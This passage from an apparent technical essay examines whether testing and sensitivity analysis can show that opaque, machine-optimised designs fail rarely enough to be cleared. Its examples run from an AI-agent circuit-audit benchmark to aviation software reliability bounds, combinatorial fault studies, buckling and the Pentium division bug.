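*HWRE-Bench* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is a closer test of fault finding for digital circuits. Language-model agents had to reverse-engineer chips they had not designed. In a case study, Claude Opus 5.5 received only the layout of a small arithmetic unit and in less than ten minutes wrote a description that matched the original over more than 250,000 simulated cycles. The group does not count this as understanding, since an agent could achieve the same match by copying out the circuit's connections.

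In the main audit task, agents received a specification and a circuit with eight planted faults, and had to write tests that would expose the faults. Under one version of the instructions, GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, spent 33% of its actions analysing the circuit's structure and passed 6 of 9 runs. Under another version, which told it to treat the circuit as a black box and build a reference model from the specification, it spent 2% of its actions on structure and passed 3 of 5. With so few runs, only a very large difference would show, but the result suggests that an agent can find planted faults without studying the mechanism if it has a complete specification. Reviewers of an opaque design, however, often have a specification that covers only the conditions its designers thought of.

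The agents' failures resemble the hidden-state problem. Of 29 failed audits, 26 missed at least one of ten faulty versions that the group had kept back, while only four wrongly rejected the correct circuit. The difficult faults involved details such as a counter's width or a zero setting that means the maximum. An agent could work out these details from the circuit's structure, but random inputs rarely trigger the faults. The circuit has 188 one-bit storage elements, which allow up to 2¹⁸⁸ (about 4 × 10⁵⁶) combinations, so no series of tests could visit them all. The agent passed 5 of 14 audits on a different chip that it could run but not inspect.

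## The case that probing cannot clear a dangerous design

Sceptics of probing accept that running a design can expose dangers, but they argue that it cannot show that a catastrophic failure is rare enough for the design to be cleared.

### What clean runs prove

Suppose the reviewer of the radar amplifier draws n sets of inputs independently from the input distribution, runs the design on each and sees no failures. If the failure probability is p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

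(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. A thousand clean runs therefore bound p at 0.3%, and showing that p is below 10⁻⁹ takes three billion. At three minutes a run, that is about 17,000 years. (The 3.6% bound from 100 clean runs in the NASA and DNV challenge matches the same calculation with a two-sided interval, which puts 2.5% in place of 5%.)

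The bound holds for any shape of g and any number of inputs, so it applies equally to a textbook amplifier and an opaque one. It requires independent runs with inputs drawn from the right distribution.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence in a bound on the failure rate means that, if the true rate were above the bound, a record as clean as the one observed would turn up at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the design has a 95% chance of being safe. The paper's example comes from a study by RAND, a US research institute. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, so an autonomous car would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe.

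### Life-critical software

The target of 10⁻⁹ comes from aviation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement that civil transport aircraft have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. The requirement excluded software faults. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini consider the requirement reasonable because the system in question is one of many on each aircraft.

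*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year by Butler and Finelli at NASA's Langley Research Center, calculates how long a direct test would take. A system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission has a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours, so a test of one unit would run for 1.14 million years on average before a single failure. Ten units would shorten the wait to about 114,000 years and 10,000 units to 114 years, but fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

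Littlewood and Strigini asked how much an observer should believe after a clean test. Suppose failures arrive at a constant unknown rate, and the observer starts out treating every rate as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure,

chance of surviving another t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and a 0.1% chance of running for another million.

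An observer could start with stronger beliefs about the system. In one worked example, the system needs an even chance of lasting a million hours, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. One prior that gives an even chance after the test already gives a 46% chance before it. Passing the test raises that to 50%, so nearly all of the confidence comes from the prior.

Engineers normally have good reasons for such beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini list a well-understood theory of how the product works, small changes to designs with a long record, simplicity, and margins against known stresses. An optimiser's layout lacks the simplicity and the long record, and the theory predicts its output without explaining its parts. It may still have margins. A reviewer can test an amplifier at temperatures well above any it will meet, which is informative if heat makes it steadily worse. Software usually has no comparable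 stress to increase.

The optimiser's track record is weak evidence too. If its last n designs all succeeded, an observer with no other information should give the next one a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of succeeding. Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which is far below the confidence a catastrophic hazard calls for.

### Accelerated tests and redundant versions

An obvious way out is to test faster than real time. Butler and Finelli give the expected time to the first failure as

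test time ≈ R × K × t / P

where R is the time needed to test one input, K is how many inputs the system handles per unit of time in service, t is the length of the mission and P is the permitted failure probability. For the same ten-hour mission, with R at a tenth of a second:

| Inputs in service | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 32 years |
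| 1 a day | 1.3 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

Accelerated testing can work for a system that acts rarely, such as an emergency shutdown. It does not help with flight control, which already handles at least ten inputs a second. Butler and Finelli add that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and that someone has to decide whether each answer was correct.

Another idea was to fix each fault as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. For one experimental program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Progress slows because testing finds the frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

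Redundancy looked more promising, since it works well for hardware. Suppose three teams write separate programs from one specification, and the system fails only when at least two programs fail on the same input. If each program fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, the chance of a system failure is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per execution, or roughly 10⁻⁸ an hour at one execution a second. Without independence, Butler and Finelli can say only that the hourly chance of failure is between zero and about one in a hundred.

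John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independent failure on 27 versions of one program. Across a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this happens because some inputs are hard for everyone, so a failure in one version is a sign that the others may fail too. Two amplifier layouts from the same optimiser might also share a weakness, because both came from a search that used the same surrogate and specification.

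Running the versions for longer cannot establish that they fail independently. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails about once in 100,000 hours, and pairs fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A 100-year test would probably produce no joint failure.

### The Wilks formula

Assumption-free sampling gives useful answers to easier questions. Nuclear engineers use a formula named after the statistician Samuel Wilks to calculate, for example, how hot the fuel's metal cladding might get in an accident. They run the simulation on 59 random sets of inputs and take the highest result, which is above the 95th percentile of the output with 95% confidence. According to *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools*, the method became popular because it is simple and fits established regulatory frameworks.

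The highest of 59 results falls below the 95th percentile only if all 59 do, and the chance of that is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.85%. With 58 runs it would be 5.1%, just over the 5% limit. The calculation depends only on whether each result is above or below the percentile, so 59 runs are enough whether the design has three inputs or three hundred.

The limit is rough. Hallee and Metzroth (2017) tested it on a normally distributed output in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*. It came out 2.31 standard deviations above the mean, while the true 95th percentile is at 1.645. Lee, of the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, found that the limit fluctuates by as much as the uncertainty it is supposed to describe, and recommends doing more runs and using a lower-ranked result instead of the highest.

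Pal and Makai object in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* that repeating the analysis often gives a higher limit. With two independent sets of 59 runs, the second set has a chance of exactly one half of giving the higher limit, by symmetry. If an analyst ran three sets and reported only the lowest limit, that limit would be below the 95th percentile about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

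The more serious limitation is that a 95th percentile doesn't limit how bad the worst 5% of results can be. Two amplifiers could both have a 95th-percentile loss of 2.5 decibels, even if one never loses more than 2.9 decibels and the other loses 20 decibels once in 1,000 draws. A set of 59 runs would miss the 20-decibel loss 94% of the time. As a test for failure, 59 clean runs show only that the failure probability p is below about 5%, the same result as the 3/n bound.

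This is more tolerable in the nuclear case, because the simulation starts from an accident that has already begun, so the remaining 5% is multiplied by the small chance of that accident. No such factor applies to the radar amplifier, because its input distribution describes ordinary driving.

### Accidents without a broken part

Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has a different objection, which more runs would not answer. She argues that many accidents in complex systems happen even though every part meets its specification, because of the way the parts affect one another. She therefore treats safety as a property of the whole system, and even a thorough study of one component can miss the danger.

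One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that sensors in the landing legs registered a brief jolt as the legs unfolded, and the software took it for touchdown and shut down the engines while the craft was still about 40 metres up. Engineers knew that unfolding the legs could produce such a signal, but the software's written requirements did not mention it. A test of the legs alone or the software alone, against its own requirements, would have found no fault.

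The radar amplifier could fail in the same way. Suppose the car's controller raises the drive power whenever the returning signal weakens. A hot amplifier loses more of the signal, so the controller raises the power, which heats the amplifier further, even though each part works as designed. If the reviewer had held drive power constant, neither her sensitivity indices nor her surrogate would show this feedback loop.

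Car makers have one standard for malfunctioning electronics, ISO 26262, and another, ISO 21448, for functions that are inadequate even though nothing has broken (Salako and Muhammad, 2026, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*).

Simulating the whole car instead of the amplifier would let the reviewer probe the loop, but the simulation has more inputs and takes longer to run, and the 3/n bound still applies.

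### Combining tests with other evidence

Few assessors rely on tests alone. Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from a group at City, University of London, lets them add what they know from design and verification without overstating it. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a complete prior distribution for the failure rate. With the conservative method, the assessor states only a few probabilities she can justify, and the analysis uses whichever prior consistent with them gives the least favourable answer.

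Zhao and colleagues apply it to the autonomous car. The makers aim for a fatality rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and the assessor states how confident she is, before any road testing, that they have succeeded. The table gives the miles without a fatality that she then needs to be 95% sure the car is at least as safe as a human driver:

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer | Miles needed |
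|---|---|
| Not used (classical bound) | 275 million |
| 10% | 476 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

For an assessor who starts with 90% confidence, the least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability on a rate of exactly 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile and the other 10% just above the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. A car with the higher rate would drive 69 million miles without a fatality 47% of the time, and a car with the lower rate would do so more than 99% of the time. The clean record therefore reduces the assessor's doubt from 10% to 5%, which is a useful gain, but the assessor was already 90% confident before the driving.

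The assessor needs some basis for the 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest backing up the machine-learning software with simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional means. The same approach could work for an opaque amplifier, backed up by a plain thermal cut-out. The assessor's confidence would then rest on the part of the system that people can trace.

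With this method, no amount of clean driving would support a claim that the car is more than 100 times safer, because the assessor never expressed any belief about rates below that goal. The least favourable prior also depends on the question. Zhao and colleagues show that using the least favourable prior for one measure of reliability to assess another leads to unjustified optimism.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) compares two ways of showing that software has a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands. An assessor who treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely needs 4,602 demands without a failure. If she keeps only the probabilities that this prior gives to three broad ranges and assumes the worst within each, she needs 46,861. Salako and Muhammad conclude that demonstrating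 ultra-high reliability often remains infeasible, and that conservative inference can help only when the prior beliefs strongly influence the result.

Their 2026 paper examines the test records. A monitor in an autonomous car can fail by braking when there is no danger or by missing a real one, and a log may record the failure without its type. They find that such a log can support "dangerously optimistic conclusions" even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. A reviewer who records that an amplifier failed but not how could have the same problem.

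### Modest targets and simulated tests

Much of the sceptics' case depends on a target failure rate of 10⁻⁹, but many designs don't need to be nearly that reliable. Showing a rate of one failure in 10,000 takes 30,000 runs without a failure, or about two months at three minutes each. Zhao and colleagues consider vehicles for restricted sites such as farms, where one failure per 1,000 miles might be acceptable. With strong prior confidence, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are enough to show this, while the classical method needs two to three times as many.

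Engineers can also arrange a system so that no single part has to be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini report that guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software had a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand, so plants needed separate protection as well. Some requirements have gone beyond such limits. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the protection system of a proposed British reactor had to reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per demand, a hundred times stricter than the figure for Sizewell B two decades earlier.

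Since 1993, the reply that has gained most strength is that greater computing power allows many more tests. Waymo, which runs driverless cars, had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles by 2020 and simulated more than 10 billion. At a millisecond per run, a surrogate of the amplifier could complete three billion runs in 35 days, but the bound of 10⁻⁹ would apply only to the surrogate. *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis* (Mendizábal Sanz, 2024), a book from Spain's nuclear regulator, represents the gap between simulation and reality as a separate term, and extra runs do not reduce it.

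Littlewood and Strigini made a similar concession in 2011. They wrote that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, and that the doubt was now whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the program that judges the answers. They also objected to readers who thought they had proposed a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. They thought the limit depended on the system and the evidence people could collect about it, and was much less severe for a reactor protection system with a few lines of code than for the software that runs air traffic control.

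## Whether failures depend on few inputs or on many together

The 3/n bound holds for any design because it assumes nothing about how the design fails. Methods that need fewer runs have to assume something, and most assume that failures involve only a few inputs at a time. If this holds for opaque designs, ranking the inputs or building a surrogate of the failure boundary can reveal much about how they fail. But if failures need six or ten conditions at once, a reviewer could study every input and every pair of inputs and find nothing wrong.

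### Cut sets and target indices

Suppose a design fails only when k independent inputs are all in their dangerous ranges, and each is in its dangerous range with probability q. Its fault tree has one AND gate over k basic events, which form a single minimal cut set, and the failure probability is p = q^k.

If the reviewer learns that one of these inputs is in its dangerous range, the chance of failure rises to q^(k−1). If she learns that it isn't, the chance falls to zero. The variance of this chance, divided by p(1 − p), is the first-order target index:

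target S = q^(k−1) × (1 − q) / (1 − q^k)

If she learns every input except that one, the chance of failure is q when the others are all in their dangerous ranges, and zero otherwise. Its variance, divided by p(1 − p) and subtracted from 1, gives the total target index:

target T = (1 − q) / (1 − q^k), which is about 1 − q when k is 2 or more

With q = 0.01, and three minutes a run:

| Inputs needed (k) | Failure probability | First-order target index | Total target index | Average wait for one random failure |
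|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² | 1 | 1 | 5 hours |
| 2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 3 weeks |
| 3 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 5.7 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.000001 | 0.99 | 570 years |

The row with k = 2 is the hidden pair. Requiring a third input divides both p and the first-order index by a hundred but leaves the total index at 0.99. With three inputs, the interaction of all three accounts for 97% of the variance of failure, interactions between pairs for about 3%, and the inputs on their own for 0.03%.

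Reliability engineers have long used a related measure, the Birnbaum importance of a component, which is the probability that the other components are in a state where this one decides whether the system fails. *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (2012) assumes that components vary independently and derives a version of this measure as a special case of an index for groups of components. For an input that is either in its dangerous range or not, the total target index equals the Birnbaum importance times q(1 − q) / p(1 − p), where q is the probability that the input is in its dangerous range and p is the probability of failure.

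Total target indices therefore identify the members of a cut set of any size, but only once the reviewer has sampled some failures. When k = 3, a thousand random runs contain no failures 99.9% of the time, and the index is then zero divided by zero. Small first-order indices are hard to estimate even with many failures. In the 600,000-run test from *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis*, some of them varied widely between repetitions, although the total indices were stable.

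The total indices also don't show how the inputs group together. Suppose A, B, C and D form two cut sets, {A, B} and {C, D}. Each input has a total target index of about 0.5, and the indices would be the same if the cut sets were {A, C} and {B, D}. Pairwise indices separate the two cases. In the first case, the index is about 0.49 for A with B and almost zero for A with C.

A reviewer who has one failing run can find a cut set more directly. She returns the inputs to their nominal values one at a time and keeps each change if the design still fails. The inputs still off nominal after one pass form a minimal cut set, provided no deviation ever cancels another. With 30 inputs this takes 30 runs, or an hour and a half.

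*FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (Papaioannou and Straub, 2024) describes a system by its cut sets and calculates the target indices from a first-order reliability analysis, with no further runs of the model. The method requires a separate failure condition for each component, which a reviewer of an opaque design does not have.

### Counting the combinations

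Diagnosing a known failure takes few runs, but finding one can take far more because there are so many combinations to try.

With 30 inputs, the variance of the output splits into 2³⁰ − 1 pieces, or about 1.07 billion. Mazo and Tournier (2024), in *An inference method for global sensitivity analysis*, estimate every piece for smaller models. For each random draw of the inputs, they replace each subset in turn with fresh values, rerun the model, and convert the results into separate interaction terms. This took 1,024 runs per draw for a 10-input model of microbial populations and 4,096 for a 12-input model of how a cell decides its fate. With 30 inputs, one draw would take about 6,100 years at three minutes a run.

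The reviewer can limit the search to small groups of inputs. Thirty inputs form 435 pairs, 27,405 groups of four and 593,775 groups of six. Each run tests one combination of values for every group at once, so she does not need a separate run for each group. A covering array is a set of runs in which every group of t inputs takes every combination of its possible values at least once. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of 34 on/off switches. They have 17 billion possible combinations, but 33 runs cover every combination for every group of three.

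If each input has v possible values, a covering array that tests every combination of values for any t inputs needs at least v^t runs, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. Covering arrays suit switches much better than inputs that matter only within a narrow range. To be sure of hitting a range that occupies 1% of an input's distribution, the reviewer has to try about 100 values. Covering every pair of inputs then takes at least 10,000 runs, and covering every triple takes at least a million, which is also the average number of random runs needed to hit one failure that depends on three such ranges. The covering array guarantees a hit, whereas a million random runs would miss a particular combination of three values 37% of the time.

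She can do much better if she can guess which input values are dangerous. Suppose she expects trouble at the extremes and sets each input at random, with equal probability, to its nominal value or its extreme, so that q is 0.5 in her experiment whatever it is in service. A failure that needs three inputs at their extremes then turns up in one run in eight, and its first-order target index rises from 0.0001 to 0.14. A failure that needs six turns up in one run in 64. This plan would suit an amplifier that overheats at its highest temperature, but not one with a resonance at some intermediate temperature.

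### How many conditions trigger software faults

The largest body of evidence that few inputs combine comes from software. In 1999 researchers at NIST began counting how many conditions it takes to trigger recorded faults. Kuhn and Reilly (2002), in *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*, classified 194 bugs in the Mozilla web browser and 171 in the Apache web server. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, added 329 error reports from a NASA scientific database and compared them with recalls of medical devices. The 2010 guide includes two more systems. The table shows the percentage of faults that a given number of conditions, or fewer, could trigger:

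| Software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (planted faults) | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

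Some famous failures needed only one condition. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost because its horizontal velocity was higher than any its predecessor had reached, and a zero in one database field disabled the network of the warship USS Yorktown.

According to NIST's *Combinatorial testing*, updated in June 2025, nobody has since found a failure that involves more than six factors. NIST's *Our Research Program* puts the number of failure reports examined in the thousands. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* cites several studies in which covering all combinations of four to six factors exposed every fault that exhaustive testing did, but adds that this does not guarantee finding all defects.

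These are strong results for software, but they count only the faults that somebody found and described. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, 233 did not contain enough information to count the conditions. Kuhn and Reilly caution that testers may have found the easier bugs first. They also note that a bug report may list settings that had nothing to do with the fault, which would make the count too high. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff (2016), in *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved*, found that hard-to-reproduce bugs tend to involve more factors.

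A fault that needs ten conditions seldom occurs, so it is seldom reported. Defenders of low-order testing can reply that a rare fault also does less harm, but rarity depends on q, the probability of each condition, as well as k, the number of conditions. A failure probability of one in a million can come from two inputs with q = 0.001, six with q = 0.1, or twenty with q = 0.5. In the last case every input is in its ordinary range, and testing every combination of twenty on/off settings takes at least a million runs.

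The 2010 guide also suggests that the numbers may be low because most decisions in code depend on few variables. Of 7,685 branching conditions in avionics software, 74% involved a single variable and 98% involved three or fewer, although one involved 19. This is a reason to expect few interacting conditions in code that people write, but it does not apply to a pattern of metal, which has no branching conditions. The 2004 paper also warns that the approach may work poorly for software that depends on sequences of events, and that testers have to divide continuous inputs into classes and assume all the values in a class behave alike.

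### Finding a few interactions among many

Other researchers search for interactions without trying every group. Their methods are efficient if only a few of the possible interactions have any effect.

Take eight inputs that a reviewer can set either to nominal ("off") or to an extreme ("on"). Suppose the amplifier loses 1 decibel of signal unless inputs 6 and 7 are both on, in which case it loses 4. Seven of the 256 possible settings are enough to find the pair:

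| Inputs on | Loss (dB) | What the reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | The loss under nominal conditions |
| All eight | 4 | Some input or combination adds 3 dB |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | 4 | Inputs 1 to 4 are not needed |
| 7, 8 | 1 | Input 5 or 6 is needed |
| 6, 7, 8 | 4 | Input 6 is needed and 5 is not |
| 6 | 1 | Input 7 or 8 is needed |
| 6, 7 | 4 | Input 7 is needed and 8 is not |

This is a form of group testing, in which one test checks many candidates together. Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, extend it to functions with many overlapping combinations. They write the output as a sum of products of on/off inputs. In the example, the loss is 1 + 3x₆x₇, where each x is 1 when the input is on and 0 when it is off. If there are s terms, each with at most d of the n inputs, their algorithm takes a number of runs proportional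 to

s × d × log(n/d)

For ten terms of up to six inputs among 30, this is about 140 runs times an unspecified constant. They also prove that no method can do much better. The algorithm in *Learning to Understand* (2024) needs a similar number of runs, but its guarantee holds only if the interactions are spread randomly among the inputs.

The algorithm of Erginbas and colleagues assumes that there are few terms and that no group of terms adds up to zero. In a measured quantity such as signal loss, terms would cancel exactly only by coincidence, but they routinely do when the output is 1 for failure and 0 for safety. Suppose A and B can each cause failure alone, so the output is x_A + x_B − x_A x_B. If everything is on and the reviewer turns A off, the design still fails because of B, so the algorithm would discard A as irrelevant.

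With yes-or-no answers, the number of runs that any method needs to find all the combinations can also grow exponentially with their size or number, according to earlier theoretical work that Erginbas and colleagues cite. A single cut set is still easy to find, and the seven runs above would work just as well with only "safe" and "failed" as answers. But finding all the cut sets in a design where many overlap may take too many runs. The reviewer should therefore search on the measured output wherever she can, and apply the threshold afterwards.

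A related family of methods uses the Fourier transform for on/off inputs. It writes the output as a weighted sum of terms, each of which depends on whether an odd or even number of the inputs in one group is on. Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria*, prove that the variance-based indices of a smooth extension of such a function are the squares of its Fourier coefficients, so recovering the large coefficients also gives the large sensitivity indices. The drawback is that a product of d inputs spreads over 2^d coefficients, which is 64 for a product of six.

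Researchers have mostly used the Fourier methods to explain language models, by masking some of the words in a text and recording how the output changes. *SPEX* (2025) describes an algorithm that scales to about 1,000 inputs. With 100 inputs, it needs about 20,000 runs to find interactions among up to five of them, which takes six weeks at three minutes a run. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of runs by a factor of ten. They noticed that when a language model's output depends on a large group of inputs, it usually also depends on smaller groups within it. Their method therefore fits decision trees, which find such nested patterns easily, and extracts the interactions from them.

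Whether nesting would help a reviewer of an opaque design depends on how she chooses her runs. If each input is on half the time, a failure that needs three inputs also produces large effects for single inputs and pairs, as the first-order index of 0.14 above shows. If she draws inputs as they occur in service, with q = 0.01, these smaller effects almost vanish and can't guide the search. Butler and colleagues also score their explanations by the share of the output's variance they capture, and in the hidden-pair example an explanation that left out the failure would capture 99.9% of it.

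It is also unclear whether interactions in a radio layout are sparse. Erginbas and colleagues tested their algorithm on networks from digital logic circuits and metabolism, and the evidence in *SPEX* concerns deep-learning models. Neighbouring tiles in a pixelated layout can affect each other electromagnetically, so there might be many real interactions.

### Optimisation and coincident buckling

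Structural engineers have known for decades that an optimised design can be unusually sensitive to small errors. Warner Koiter showed in his 1945 doctoral thesis that tiny errors of shape can greatly reduce the load at which some thin structures buckle. In one common case the loss of strength grows with the two-thirds power of the error, so reducing the error a thousandfold reduces the loss only a hundredfold.

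In the 1970s Michael Thompson and Giles Hunt, at University College London, warned that optimisation can increase this sensitivity. A thin-walled column of fixed weight can fail by wrinkling, when its walls buckle locally, or by bowing, when the whole column bends. Spreading the material outward makes the column harder to bow, but it also makes the walls thinner and easier to wrinkle. The design with the highest calculated failure load is therefore the one in which both happen at the same load.

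A simplified energy formula shows why this matters. Let a be the size of the wrinkles, b the amount of bowing, L the load, and L_a and L_b the loads at which the column would wrinkle or bow on its own:

V = ½(L_a − L)a² + ½(L_b − L)b² − c a²b

The last term represents how wrinkles make the column easier to bow, and c sets the size of this effect. For a given a, the energy is lowest when b = ca²/(L_b − L). Substituting this value turns the terms in b into −c²a⁴/[2(L_b − L)], which weakens the column as the wrinkles grow. The closer L_b is to L_a, the larger this term is when the column is about to wrinkle. When the two loads are equal, the loss of strength grows with the square root of the error, so making the error a thousand times smaller makes the loss only about 32 times smaller.

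An analyst could describe this failure with two inputs, the errors in the wrinkling and bowing patterns. But each pattern runs over the whole column, so describing the same failure by the wall's thickness and position at each point takes hundreds of inputs. The number of inputs involved in a failure therefore depends partly on how the analyst describes them.

Suppose a layout fails when the sum of 100 independent, normally distributed tile errors exceeds four standard deviations of that sum. This happens about three times in 100,000. In the units that fail, the tile errors average only 0.42 of a tile's standard deviation, so an inspector measuring one tile at a time would see little wrong. A surrogate can find this failure easily, because the margin shrinks steadily as the sum grows and a straight-line fit needs only about a hundred runs. A failure that involves only three inputs is much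 harder to find if all three must fall in narrow ranges and the margin does not change outside them.

### Highly optimised tolerance

Carlson and Doyle argue more generally, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, that optimised systems are robust to the hazards their designers planned for and fragile to others. Their model is a forest on a 32 × 32 grid whose cells each hold a tree or are empty. A spark lands on one cell, more often in some parts of the forest than in others, and burns every tree connected to that cell. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees afterwards.

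A program adds trees one at a time, each where it raises the expected yield most. The result is a dense forest divided by firebreaks, with small compartments where sparks are common and large ones where they are rare. Its yield can exceed 90%. But a single tree growing in a firebreak lets fire through, while small changes to a random forest have little effect. If sparks land evenly instead of in the pattern used to place the trees, the forest burns in large fires more often than in small ones. Carlson and Doyle note that designers can protect against such surprises by accepting a lower yield.

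Carlson and Doyle stress that their model does not realistically represent any specific system. Critics have focused on its claim that optimisation produces a power law in the sizes of failures. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that the derivation already assumes other power laws. This objection does not affect the point about firebreaks.

The forest is better evidence of fragility than of complicated interactions. A fire crosses a firebreak when a tree grows in the break and a spark lands on one side. Each firebreak has many cells where a tree could grow, so the forest has many two-member cut sets. A reviewer can find pairs more easily than groups of six, but finding many pairs still takes many runs, because sparse recovery needs more runs as the number of interactions grows.

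### Layouts found by machine search

A pixelated radio layout resembles the optimised forest in that the search scores each trial layout under fixed conditions, so it does not reward tolerance to heat or to errors in tile size unless the designers include them in the score. The buckling argument may also apply. A search that raises the smallest of several margins tends to stop where several are equal, for example where the loss is at its limit at three frequencies in the band. The layout then has more ways to fail, each perhaps with a single cause. But equal margins are not evidence that the causes reinforce one another, as wrinkling and bowing do, and the radio-frequency passives have no obvious equivalent of buckling.

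The evolved tone discriminator gives some direct evidence. Some of its cells had a noticeable effect only when Thompson held several constant at once, so an analysis of single faults would have missed them. But the circuit worked over about twice the temperature range it was exposed to during evolution, which is better than the forest model suggests. This is one circuit, evolved on physical hardware, whereas searches for pixelated layouts use simulations or neural networks.

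NIST's fault counts cover only software. Zhou and Sengupta repaired pixelated layouts but did not look for combinations of errors that would make a good layout fail.

A laboratory could directly count the conditions each failure depends on, using optimised and textbook layouts that meet the same specification. For each layout, it would sample operating conditions and tile errors until the layout failed, then return the inputs to nominal one at a time to find a minimal cut set. With 324 tiles and three minutes a run, reducing each failure would take about 16 hours. Reducing a hundred would take about ten weeks on one machine, not counting the time to find them. If many small errors added up to cause a failure, the cut set would have dozens of members, and the laboratory would need to look for a simpler description of the inputs, such as the pattern the errors form together.

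## What can be inferred about conditions that were never sampled

However few inputs a failure needs, a reviewer can run the design at only a finite number of settings. Suppose she has simulated the radar amplifier, whose true response is g, at a thousand settings, and every run was safe. A second design could have the response g plus a spike, a narrow bump centred on a setting she did not try. The bump is tall enough to cross the failure threshold and falls to zero before it reaches any setting she did try. The second design fails in the middle of the bump but gives the same thousand outputs, so no analysis of those outputs can tell the two designs apart.

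Any claim about a particular setting that nobody ran rests on an assumption about the function. Random sampling needs no such assumption because it supports a weaker claim. The 3/n bound limits the total probability of the spikes but gives no information about where they are or whether any exist.

### The Pentium division bug

Real products can have such spikes. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College, noticed that an Intel Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions. The division circuit used a lookup table in which five entries held 0 instead of 2. Almost no divisions used those entries. In the best-known example, the chip divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and returned 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

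Intel estimated that the flawed Pentium would get one random division in nine billion wrong, so a billion random tests would have had only about a 10% chance of hitting the bug. A finished chip that does a million divisions a second gets through nine billion in two and a half hours, if the testers have another source of correct answers. A simulation of the chip's logic running at ten divisions a second would take 29 years.

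The failures followed a pattern. The divisor 3,145,727 is one less than 3 × 2²⁰, and 824,633,702,441, the divisor that first troubled Nicely, is just below 3 × 2³⁸. An engineer who knew about the lookup table could have aimed tests at each of its entries, but a tester who saw only inputs and outputs would have seen a function that was smooth and correct all around the failures.

### A limit on steepness

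The most direct way to exclude spikes is to assume that the output cannot change too fast. Scale every input to run from 0 to 1, and let m be the margin, the distance from the output to the failure threshold. The assumption, known as a Lipschitz condition, is that for any two settings

|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ L × (largest change in any one input)

Suppose each input is scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the margin changes by at most L = 20 decibels when no input changes by more than 1, and proportionally less for smaller changes. A run with a margin of 3 decibels then rules out failure at every setting within 0.15 of it in each input. That box covers up to 9% of the space with two inputs, but at most six parts in a million with ten.

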